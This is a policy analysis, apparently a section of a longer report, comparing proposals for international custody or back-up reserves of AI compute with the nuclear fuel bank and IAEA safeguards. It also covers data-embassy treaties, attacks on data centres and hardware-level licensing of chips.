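Unlike those three institutions, the fourth, a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership", would own compute, and a great deal of it. Belfield argues for it largely on grounds of cost. If past trends continued, a training run in 2030 might take about 10^29 FLOP and need a data centre with tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. That much computing capacity would exceed Stanford HAI's 2026 estimate for the whole world. Very few companies could pay for such a cluster alone, and governments might prefer to share the cost. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if the trend did not continue, or if developers learned to spread training efficiently over many smaller sites.

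The partnership would grow in stages. The United States, its allies and leading AI companies would promise to buy the next generation of chips before production began, because the current generation would already be reserved. They would build a cluster in the United States, guarded by the American national security services, and train one frontier model on it as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster.

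Belfield's main model is the F-35 fighter programme, which partner countries joined at different levels depending on how much they paid. A country's level affected how much technology it received and how soon it got its aircraft. The AI partnership would probably have a similar hierarchy. The United States would make the main decisions, and the allies could object or leave. Belfield concedes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

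The design becomes international custody only in its fourth stage, when the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national frontier projects. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or only to the partnership, for a fixed period. Once it had moved on to the next generation, the partnership could pass the older chips to licensed companies and public bodies in member countries. Belfield would not ban companies outside the partnership from training frontier models, but their chips would always be at least one generation behind. Belfield acknowledges that this would reduce the number of Western frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, and that less competition could mean less variety in how people develop AI.

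Belfield compares this arrangement to a central enrichment plant that ships fuel to inspected power stations. The partnership would train a model on its cluster. Members could send queries to the model at the central site, or the partnership could transfer the weights to licensed organisations in each country. Inspectors would have to make sure those organisations did not copy the weights or retrain the model to do something dangerous.

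Relying on such a plant is a much larger commitment than having a fuel bank as a backup. Members of Belfield's partnership would rely on the central cluster for every new frontier model, and in the later stages their own companies could not buy the chips to build a rival cluster.

China could not join the partnership. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, chiefly because of the risk of espionage. The partnership might still reassure Beijing, because it would be hard to hide a training run in a single large project with many participants, and the project could accept inspections like those used in arms control. Countries in the Global South are not among the founding members either, and Belfield leaves open what they would get.

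Belfield ranks the partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one. The partnership comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are one writer's judgements. The legitimacy ranking is open to question because it rests on several democracies taking part, yet Belfield expects one of them to keep the final say.

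Belfield also uses the phrase "compute haven" for a country that attracts AI developers by leaving them unregulated. The phrase is easy to confuse with "safe haven", which means nearly the opposite. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement could refuse to sell advanced chips to a compute haven.

### Moving the chips into watched sites

Two more recent designs begin with the chips already in use. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft international agreement to halt the development of AI more capable than humans. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the size of training runs. Members would gather all AI chips, except those in small clusters, into declared sites where monitors could check how operators used them.

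Under MIRI's draft, the existing owners would keep their chips and could use them for any work within the limits. An international body would monitor the chips but not hold them, so the arrangement is closer to IAEA safeguards than to a bank. The penalties would be much harsher than the IAEA's. Members could impose sanctions on any country, signatory or not, that tried to build the forbidden systems, and could use force as a last resort.

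The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a design from 2026, goes further by proposing an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would take charge of most frontier compute and concentrate it in a few secure facilities. The organisation would begin with the largest existing training centres and merge them over time. It would cover chips for running models as well as for training them. Only facilities it supervised could do AI research above a computing-power threshold, which would fall as algorithms improved.

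The argument for gathering the chips is that inspectors would struggle to track them if they stayed scattered. A developer can increasingly split a training run between data centres, or get more from an existing model by running many copies at once. Inspectors who looked only for very large training runs could miss both. With most chips in a few places, the organisation could continuously monitor everything its models did.

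Member states would run the organisation's models on monitored chips, for approved purposes. Quotas would reflect population and need, so a large, poor country might receive more computing time than it could buy today. As trust grew, governments would regain control of a larger share of the chips, though only to run approved models. The strategy does not specify who would hold legal title to the chips in the meantime. The companies that had paid for them would receive very different amounts under a forced sale, a lease or a seizure.

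The organisation would have strong executive powers at the start, like the European Coal and Steel Community, to which six countries gave authority over two of their main industries in the 1950s. A member that broke the rules would lose access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to general computing power. A large enough minority of the other members could switch chips off remotely, because a government might seize the machines on its own soil. The facilities would stand far from cities because, in an extreme case, a state could fire missiles at a data centre.

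Membership would be open to all, but staying out would be risky. The strategy encourages willing countries to announce in advance which AI projects they would regard as threats and might act against, partly to press reluctant governments into joining. Membership would therefore be only weakly voluntary, whereas a country deciding whether to buy from the Kazakh bank faces no comparable pressure.

### Access as a reward for good conduct

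*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) addresses a different concern, the position of countries with few chips. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research showing that only 39 countries host data centres of the large public cloud services, and that only 30 of those have the type of chip that AI needs. Open models are one of the few ways for other countries to build AI of their own. Gomes argues that restricting those models would push many users towards smuggled chips, foreign services and other options that nobody monitors.

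The remedy is to leave the models open and put checks into the chips. Gomes suggests three rules to begin with:

- A training run above a certain size would produce a signed record of how much computing it used and on which chips.
- The most capable models would run only as registered copies, so that nobody could secretly duplicate them.
- Chips would have to confirm at regular intervals that they were complying, and would lose some of their functions if they did not.

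A body similar to the IAEA would set the standards and examine the records. Regional organisations such as the African Union and Mercosur would do much of the checking, so that richer countries would not control all of it. Owners would keep their chips and data centres.

Gomes mentions "governed compute pools" only at the end of the list of penalties. A country that broke the rules would first have to correct the problem under closer monitoring. If it kept breaking the rules, it would lose its certification. After serious or repeated violations, the agency would refer the case to an enforcement body, and other states might respond with export controls or exclude the country from the pools. Gomes does not explain who would build or own the pools, or how large they would be.

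Exclusion from a shared pool would penalise countries very unevenly. It would hardly affect the countries most able to train a dangerous model, the United States and China, because they have large clusters of their own. A country that ran its hospitals on the pool would feel the loss at once. The countries Gomes most wants to help would therefore have the most to lose from a dispute with the agency.

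Gomes does point to one idea that might lead to a real pool. Sastry and colleagues suggested that several states could jointly build large-scale compute for the Global South, sharing the cost and the risk. Its members would share a permanent facility and use it every day.

### The six designs compared

| Design | Who owns the chips | Who runs them | Compute covered | Is joining voluntary? | Who may use it | Cost of a breach | Type |
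|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative, Ho and colleagues | Not specified; possibly the companies it buys from | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Members, especially underserved countries | Not specified | Neither |
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | MAGIC at its own site; existing owners elsewhere | MAGIC above the training limit; existing operators below it | All training above the limit | Yes, but outsiders lose chip imports | Vetted researchers; members share the results | Loss of chip imports | Custody of frontier training |
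| Allied partnership, Belfield | The partnership | The partnership and its companies, led by Washington | One cluster at first; later most or all of the allies' largest runs | Yes, for invited allies | Users in member countries | Loss of advanced chips, under the linked agreement | Custody in its later stages |
| MIRI draft agreement | Existing owners | Existing operators, with outside monitors | All but small clusters | By treaty, but outsiders also face penalties | Existing users, within the training limits | Sanctions; force as a last resort | Neither |
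| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | Not settled | The new organisation | Most frontier compute | Formally yes, under heavy pressure | Member states, for approved uses | Loss of models, then of compute; remote shutdown; in extreme cases, attack | Custody |
| Governed compute pools, Gomes | Not specified for the pools; existing owners elsewhere | Not specified for the pools | Size of the pools not specified | Voluntary at first | Countries in good standing, by implication | Closer monitoring, loss of certification, export controls, loss of the pools | Neither |

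Two of the classifications are debatable. MAGIC is classed as custody, even though it would hold few of the world's chips, because nobody else could use theirs for the most advanced training. MIRI's draft would cover far more chips but is not classed as custody, because the owners would keep running them. Someone who cares more about who can stop a training run than about who operates the data centre might reasonably put both in the same category.

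### The missing back-up reserve

None of the proposals in the table is for a back-up reserve, although that is the part of the nuclear system that governments built. The most likely reason is that most of these writers were worried about dangerous AI or a race between states, and a small emergency stock would do little about either. Ho and colleagues and Gomes do care about access, but mainly for countries that have never had enough AI or computing power, rather than for countries that lose a supplier.

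French officials have come closer to paying for shared capacity. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who led France's AI summit, called for a €500 million international fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries. Both are development aid, and neither would necessarily leave spare computing capacity for a country whose supplier had just cut off its access.

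The designers of a reserve would have to decide who is eligible and how they pay, as the IAEA has already done for uranium. They would also have to decide whether to hold models as well as chips, and how long a country could use the machines. Unlike uranium, which leaves the bank permanently, a cluster would be borrowed, and the ministry using it may still need it a year later, when another member asks for help.

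## Is computing power enough like uranium for the analogy to hold?

Uranium leaves a fuel bank for good, whereas a compute bank would get its chips back. How much this and several other differences matter depends on the kind of compute bank. Some differences would make a back-up reserve far more expensive than a nuclear fuel bank but hardly affect international custody. Others would make it easier for a secret project to evade an international custodian but would not affect a reserve.

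### The case for the comparison

Sastry and colleagues compare the supply chains for uranium and chips in an appendix to their paper on compute. Refineries turn mined uranium into a concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment plants make into reactor fuel or bomb material. Factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both chains are long and expensive, and outsiders can measure useful properties in each, such as the uranium's level of enrichment or the number of operations a chip performs per watt. Sastry and colleagues think serial numbers, inspections and satellite images could help account for chips as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material.

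An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that the two technologies are more different than alike, but accepts the analogy's central point that training an advanced model requires advanced chips, just as making a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium.

Chips also come from fewer firms. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, restricts sales of goods that have civilian uses but could help a weapons programme. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain, all of them in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a whole list of nuclear goods against the steps in the chip supply chain with the fewest suppliers, but a body trying to control the supply needs only a few such steps.

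The same concentration would make a compute reserve harder to stock than a uranium one. The IAEA could buy its uranium by open tender and insist that the sale carry no conditions. A compute bank would have to buy most of its chips from a few American designers, under whatever US export rules were in force, and buy replacements from them every few years.

Sastry and colleagues give the nuclear regime some credit for the small number of nuclear-armed states and the absence of nuclear terrorism, although North Korea evaded the rules. Most of that credit belongs to inspections and export controls. The fuel bank has apparently never sold any uranium, and the monopoly proposed in 1946 was never created, so the regime's record provides little evidence about either precedent for a compute bank.

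In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare the strategic importance of AI chips to that of uranium in the nuclear era, and they too conclude that governments should track high-end chips. They also want governments to keep these chips from terrorists and small pariah states. They would leave the great powers' chips where they are, and they urge states to manufacture more at home.

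### Lending the centrifuges

Sastry and colleagues admit in a footnote that comparing chips with uranium is slightly inexact. Uranium is the material that an enrichment plant processes, whereas a chip is a machine that processes data. The chip's nuclear counterpart is therefore a centrifuge, the spinning device that enriches uranium, and a data centre corresponds to the whole enrichment plant.

The fuel bank stores a finished product so that countries have less reason to own centrifuges, but a bank that lent out chips would be lending the equivalent of the centrifuges. A buyer cannot make a bomb from the bank's uranium without enriching it further, which requires the IAEA's agreement. A ministry that borrowed a cluster to read medical scans could use the same machines to train a different model, so the bank's staff would have to monitor the work as it ran.

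Access to a finished model, which the Frontier AI Collaborative would distribute, is the closest equivalent in AI to reactor fuel. Computing power is more like the enrichment plants that produce the fuel. International custody of data centres therefore has a closer precedent in the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which proposed that an international authority run the enrichment plants itself, than in a fuel bank.

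### The size and price of a useful cluster

A simple formula gives the amount of training that a cluster can do:

Training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100%, partly because chips wait for data from one another. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose only slightly each year in a small sample of 22 models, so most of the growth in training runs has come from the other three terms.

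At 35% utilisation, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, together perform 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second. A run of ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, therefore comes to about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is just over half the size of the Grok 4 run, the largest in Epoch AI's summary. The same cluster could match the Grok 4 run in about five and a half months. The largest runs are probably bigger now, because the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the largest run would have grown from Grok 4's size at its release in July 2025 to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, some 16 times the example. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that developers have also put a lot of compute into experiments that make training more efficient,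 so the real figure may be lower.

Meta's data centre at Los Lunas, New Mexico, gives an idea of the price. Before an expansion in October 2026, it had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, at an estimated cost of $3.3 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The same capacity would cost about $3.1 billion at the cost per chip of the much larger Abilene site, and about $5 billion at New Carlisle's.

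The fuel bank cost $150 million, which should also cover about 20 years of operation. The cluster costs 22 times as much, excluding electricity. For $150 million, a compute bank could buy about 4,500 H100-equivalents at the Los Lunas rate, and they would need more than five years to complete the 90-day run. A reserve that only ran existing models would not need to do such a run, though, and a few thousand chips could probably serve a fair number of hospitals and ministries.

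### Idle chips and old chips

If nobody asks for the IAEA's uranium in Kazakhstan this year, all of it will still be available next year, but computing time can't be stored. If 100,000 chips stand idle for 90 days, the work they could have done is lost, and the owner still pays nearly as much as if they had been running.

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in the United States costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the equipment spread over its working life. The model's assumptions imply that electricity accounts for only about $590 million of this, so switching the machines off would save roughly 7%. Scaled down to the 87 megawatts of the Los Lunas site before its expansion, the cost is around $700 million a year, or $2 million for each day on standby. At that rate, the cluster would use up the fuel bank's whole budget in about eleven weeks.

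The managers could recover much of this by renting the chips to researchers and companies, on condition that the renters gave them up whenever a member state had an emergency. The reserve would then be more like the spare power stations that grid operators call on at short notice than a store of fuel.

The chips would lose value even if they were rented out. Epoch AI reports that the cost of frontier training has risen 3.5-fold a year while the compute used has risen fivefold, which implies that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year earlier. After four years, a buyer could get the equivalent of the $3.3 billion cluster for about $800 million, a quarter of the original price. The old chips would probably sell for less than that, because new ones do the same work with less electricity. The members would have to pay for a replacement soon afterwards.

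The chips' working life is uncertain. In Epoch AI's model of the one-gigawatt site, a three-year life raises the yearly cost to about $13 billion, and a seven-year life lowers it to $7 billion.

The four-year-old cluster could still perform 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, but it would have fallen far behind the largest clusters. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents was the largest in the world in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. By March 2026 the largest site had nearly seven times that capacity.

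A health ministry might not mind using old chips, because it needs a model that works, not necessarily a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips, but some comes from more efficient models, which also run on old chips. A reserve might therefore be more useful to its members after four years than when it was new.

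Chips age quickly, which mostly makes it easier for a compute bank to keep control of them. A government could hide uranium for decades and use it when it chose, but Belfield points out that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is soon out of date. A state that seized the chips on its territory would begin to fall behind within a few years if the other members controlled new supplies.

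### No agreed equivalent of a bomb's worth

The IAEA's inspectors work with fixed amounts called "significant quantities", each roughly what a state would need for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A policy brief from PRCP (2024), a peace research centre in Prague, argues that an equivalent amount for compute would never stay fixed, because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of compute can do.

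A custodian would need a threshold for training compute to decide which training runs to control. Belfield describes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass that mark was Grok 3, in February 2025. If trends continue, there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Belfield expects governments to raise the limit over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. MAGIC and the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would lower theirs as algorithms improved. Both positions are reasonable, but each has a drawback. A custodian that raised its limit would stop controlling models it had once thought dangerous, while one that lowered it would soon be supervising hundreds of routine projects.

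Compute is also only a rough guide to a model's ability. According to Transformer, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A developer with a better training method gets more capability from each FLOP, whereas a kilogram of uranium-235 is equally useful to any competent bomb-maker.

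Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, add that AI has no sharp line like the one between states with and without nuclear weapons. Even one old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves. They accept that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might create such a line, but consider this unproven.

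A compute reserve can operate without a threshold for how many chip-hours are enough to make a weapon, because its staff could ration those hours according to each member's need.

### Copied models and scattered training

Running a model does not use up its weights the way a reactor uses up its fuel. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights. Information about weapon design has spread without giving many countries a bomb, because building one still requires fissile material, whereas anyone with a model's weights and moderate technical skill can use the model without training it. A single theft of weights could therefore undermine a custodian's control even if it guarded every large cluster in the world.

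Someone who stole an AI system would still need chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A thief with a few hundred chips couldn't replace a national workforce, but might have enough for a serious cyberattack.

A ministry with the right to hold a model's weights can keep a copy ready for an emergency, which makes a reserve easier to run.

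Custody also becomes harder if developers can divide a training run between several sites. They normally keep the chips together because communication over long distances slows training. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google and OpenAI trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters. The length of training runs has been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year. When runs can't get much longer, developers will need more chips at once, and Epoch AI suggests they may get them by using more clusters.

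If a developer split the 100,000-chip cluster evenly between ten sites, each would draw less than 9 megawatts. Such sites would be much harder to spot in satellite images than a single site drawing 87 megawatts. But Google and OpenAI have access to some of the largest data centres in the world, so their experience does not show that a secret project could manage with dozens of small sites.

### The Chatham House critique

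Afina and Lewis (2023) rejected the comparison in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for Chatham House, a policy institute in London. They call the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful but argue that the reasons for this success do not apply to AI. Nuclear weapons require special materials, which inspectors can detect from even the tiniest traces. AI is essentially software, with uses throughout society, and open models make it even harder to contain.

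Afina and Lewis also argue that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown the world what nuclear weapons could do, whereas in 2023 they saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. They would prefer a staged approval process for AI products, like the US Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, and an international scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, neither of which would need to hold any chips.

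Belfield replies that a trained model may be software, but training it takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can monitor. This argument works for future training runs but not for models that people have already downloaded. Sastry and colleagues and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* both accept that chips give off no radiation, so customs officers can't detect them the way they detect nuclear material. Manufacturers could partly make up for this by registering each chip before it left the factory. The managers of a reserve would have little trouble, since they would only have to track their own chips.

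Belfield sees remarkable agreement among the main governments that frontier AI could threaten national security, and expects tests of new models to show how serious the threat is. The critique dates from June 2023, so its view of the evidence of danger cannot settle the matter now. But even full agreement about the danger might not be enough. Governments knew what an atomic bomb could do in 1946, and the Baruch Plan still failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study is covered in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from limiting the spread of weapons.

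The objection that AI chips have many uses is harder to answer. Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, while AI has applications across the economy. Belfield replies that state-of-the-art AI chips are only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls could leave phones and laptops alone. But those chips also do a lot of ordinary work, and most of them probably do not serve the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that even OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A body that took charge of most AI chips would also take charge of computing for many businesses that have nothing to do with frontier models.

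*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a useful precedent. The convention controls the ingredients of chemical weapons, many of which have ordinary industrial uses, and companies still make and use them under inspection. This is a model for monitoring privately held chips, but it gives little support for moving them into international custody.

Horowitz and Kahn also think chips are too hard to withhold, because smugglers already get them into China and Chinese firms may eventually make equally good ones. They say nuclear technology is different because it depends on scarce raw materials, but this overstates the difference. Uranium turned out to be plentiful, and the hard part is enriching it. The better comparison is between enrichment plants and chip factories, and states have learned to build both despite export controls.

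Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against critics who reject it because the technologies differ. Researchers use nuclear history to describe rivalry between states more precisely, to identify policies that are likely to fail, and to get ambitious ideas considered, and none of these uses requires the technologies to be closely alike. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but proposals for compute banks also borrow an institution, which will work only if chips resemble uranium in the respects it depends on.

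### Which differences break which model

| Feature of compute | Back-up reserve | International custody |
|---|---|---|
| Idle time is lost and chips age quickly | Breaks the one-off stockpile; members must pay every year | Little harm, and hoarding becomes harder |
| A chip is the machine, not the fuel | Staff must check how borrowers use it | No harm |
| Few companies supply the chips | The bank depends on them and their governments | Helps |
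| Anyone with the weights can copy them | Helps | Breaks it for any model whose weights leak |
| Better algorithms need less compute | Helps | Breaks it gradually, as smaller clusters become sufficient |
| Training can take place across several sites | No harm | Would break it if many small sites were enough |
| No fixed amount is dangerous | No harm | Makes the limit hard to set, but does not break it |
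| Chips have many ordinary uses | No harm | Greatly widens the custodian's job, but does not break it |
| Chips give off no radiation | No harm | Makes smuggling easier, but does not break it |

A reserve can still work despite these differences if its members treat it as a service they must fund indefinitely, rather than as a store.

The amount of compute needed for a dangerous model is likely to keep falling, which is a problem for custody that money alone can't solve. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may affect when a capability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads at all. On that view, an international custodian of compute would give governments time to prepare their defences, whereas the consultants of 1946 wanted their monopoly to be permanent.

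## How would a secured international facility be run and checked?

Nobody has built an international facility for AI chips, so its founders would have to draw its rules from other institutions. The IAEA's agreement with Kazakhstan is one model, but it covers cylinders of uranium that are stored until needed. A "data embassy" is a closer model for working computers. It is a data centre in one country that holds another government's systems, and the host's officials may not enter it without permission.

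### The host-state agreement

Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first data-embassy treaty on 20 June 2017. Luxembourg provides space in a data centre that its government owns, and Estonia's information-system authority is responsible for security, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. Monaco launched a similar site in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

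The Luxembourg Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill to approve the treaty, reproduces all ten of its articles. No Luxembourg official may enter the premises without the consent of Estonia's representative, though the treaty presumes consent in a fire or similar emergency. The premises are exempt from search and seizure, and the equipment is immune from every form of legal process. Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own sites, and it may not censor or restrict communications. The government's notes on the bill explain that the site is not legally an embassy, so it needed its own treaty.

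A compute bank could copy most of these clauses, but its agreement would also have to protect its staff. The treaty gives no immunity to individuals. A compute bank would have engineers and guards living in the host country, and the host could pressure them by arresting them or refusing their visas.

The host could also shut down the machines from outside the building by cutting the power, because a large cluster depends on the local grid. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), which proposes a general framework for data embassies, suggests time-limited protections so that a surge in the host's own demand does not displace foreign users.

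The ban on entry also creates a problem for the host. Luxembourg's treaty forbids any use of the premises that conflicts with the treaty's purpose, but Luxembourg cannot enter to check. This hardly matters for stored records, but a government might reasonably refuse to host a cluster that could train a dangerous model unless somebody it trusted could check the work. The agreement would therefore have to admit international inspectors while keeping the host's police out.

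Some governments have tried to create data embassies through domestic law instead of treaties. Bahrain allows foreign law to apply in designated cloud facilities, subject to case-by-case approval. Saudi Arabia's regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that, according to the law firm Reed Smith, provides for three types of site. A private hub would hold only a foreign state's data, under that state's law. In an extended hub, companies could host services too. A virtual hub would let a private provider serve its customers under the law of a designated foreign state. *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the draft had not yet become law, and the World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May 2026.

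A host can usually pass a law faster than it can negotiate a treaty, but it can also change that law on its own. Under the Saudi draft, the Council of Ministers could end any agreement in order to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty. The guest's privileges would then last for an agreed period or for up to 120 days, depending on the type of hub. In 120 days, a compute bank could finish a 90-day training run, but it could hardly build a replacement site. Either party can also leave the Luxembourg treaty, but only with 24 months' notice.

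Data embassies are a much better precedent for a back-up reserve than for international custody. A data embassy is meant to leave the guest government in full control, under its own law, of whatever it runs abroad, but a custodian would need the power to refuse or stop a tenant's work.

### What stops the host from taking the chips

If Luxembourg broke its treaty, Estonia could take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision would be final. Each side has two months to appoint one of them, and after three months either can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make any missing appointments. The treaty sets no deadline for the ruling, so a host that had seized a cluster under a similar treaty could keep using it until the arbitrators ruled.

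A host country would also be more tempted to seize a compute bank. Luxembourg would gain very little by seizing a few racks of Estonian storage equipment, but a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be worth around $3.3 billion when new and could keep working for its new owner. Legal protection therefore needs to be backed by some technical safeguards.

One idea is to build chips that stop working unless their permission is regularly renewed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which each chip has an allowance that falls with every computation, and a signed electronic licence tops it up. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops working. In a milder version, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1% of its normal performance.

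If the bank renewed the allowances once a week from outside the host country, a host that seized the chips just after a renewal could run them for up to a week before they stopped. At 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second, that would give it about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 4% of what xAI needed to train Grok 4.

No manufacturer has yet made such a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have the feature. A compute bank could skip most of the second wait by buying new chips for its own site, if it could persuade a designer such as Nvidia to make them.

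The locks would also have to withstand a government that has the chips. A well-equipped state laboratory can open a chip and alter its circuits, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A weakness inserted during design or manufacture would be worse because it would affect every chip in the batch. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, therefore calls for several countries to audit the hardware and software together before anyone relies on them.

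The bank could also spread its chips across several host countries, as the IAEA's Statute requires for nuclear material, so that no single seizure would take them all. This would need no new technology, but it would be somewhat less convenient than using a single site.

### Attacks from outside

A host-state agreement does not stop a third country from attacking the facility. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. They hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly and damaged one in Bahrain with a nearby strike. The attacks followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, an industry body, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

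The buildings suffered structural damage and lost power, and water from fire suppression caused more damage. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that if one fails, the others can take over. In the UAE, the drones knocked out two of the three zones. Banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service reported disruption. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there. AWS declined to comment on the claim.

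Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again later in March, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that in July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site there with cruise missiles, but this is only the attacker's account.

AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption in the first days as localised and limited. But the struck sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) reported that some customers had permanently lost data.

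AWS keeps the data-centre zones in each region within 100 kilometres of one another. They are far enough apart for the region to survive a fire or a local power cut, but an attacker can reach several sites on the same day. As AP points out, the guards, fences and cameras at such sites are meant to keep out intruders, and buildings of this size are hard to hide. A back-up reserve would need sites on different continents, and each member would need a copy of its models and data elsewhere.

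The bank could refuse military work, which would remove the reason Iran gave. But a hostile government would have to believe that the bank was refusing it, and would have reason to doubt this if the bank kept its tenants' code secret.

Protecting a custodian's site against missiles could defeat part of its purpose. Under the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, governments must be able to destroy the site in an extreme case. Building it under a mountain would make it safer from Iran's drones, but also harder for those governments to destroy.

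### From application to running job

The existing designs for AI leave daily operation mostly open, but the hardware literature has enough detail for a plausible procedure. Take the health ministry that has lost its American cloud supplier and wants to run its scan-reading model on the reserve:

1. The ministry applies, stating who will use the machines, for what purpose, on how many chips and for how long. Staff confirm its identity, much as a bank does for a new customer.
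2. Staff set aside a group of chips and separate it from the rest of the cluster. The chips produce a signed report of the software that controls them.
3. The ministry's engineers check the report from their own offices. If it is correct, they send the encrypted model and then the key that unlocks it inside the chips.
4. While the model runs, meters record how much computing it uses, and staff compare the total with the application.
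5. When the ministry leaves, it cancels its key and the staff wipe the machines.

The ministry holds the key that unlocks its model, and the bank holds the key that lets the chips work, so neither can run the model without the other.

Under international custody, a model's weights stay at the facility. A laboratory that held the only key could later refuse to let anyone else run the model, but if the facility's staff held it, a single corrupt employee might be able to copy the weights. The obvious compromise is to divide the key so that the laboratory and the facility must both take part before anything leaves the site.

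A custodian would also want several governments to approve each large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to the rule that two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. The chips would start only after all required parties had signed electronically. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear who should sign or what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

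If seven governments hold keys and all seven must sign, any one of them can block a run by doing nothing. If only five must sign, it takes three governments to block a run. Even collecting five signatures would be slow for a hospital whose scanners had stopped working. A reserve would do better to set its conditions in advance and let its director apply them, as the IAEA's fuel bank does.

### Keeping tenants apart

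The staff have physical access to the machines, so the ministry needs assurance that they cannot read its patients' scans or copy its model. Part of this assurance comes from a "trusted execution environment", a sealed area of a chip that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. Nvidia's H100 has one. The signed report in step 2 relies on keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, and the chip checks that its control software is genuine before it starts.

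An attacker can sometimes get around the seal by inferring what a chip is doing from tiny changes in its power use or timing. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's older version, SGX, and designers of such systems generally don't try to defend against sophisticated physical attacks. The implementations that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews could not cover many chips at once, although Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the method can withstand every state's intelligence services. Governments should not rely on the seal to protect military secrets, though it would probably stop a curious technician.

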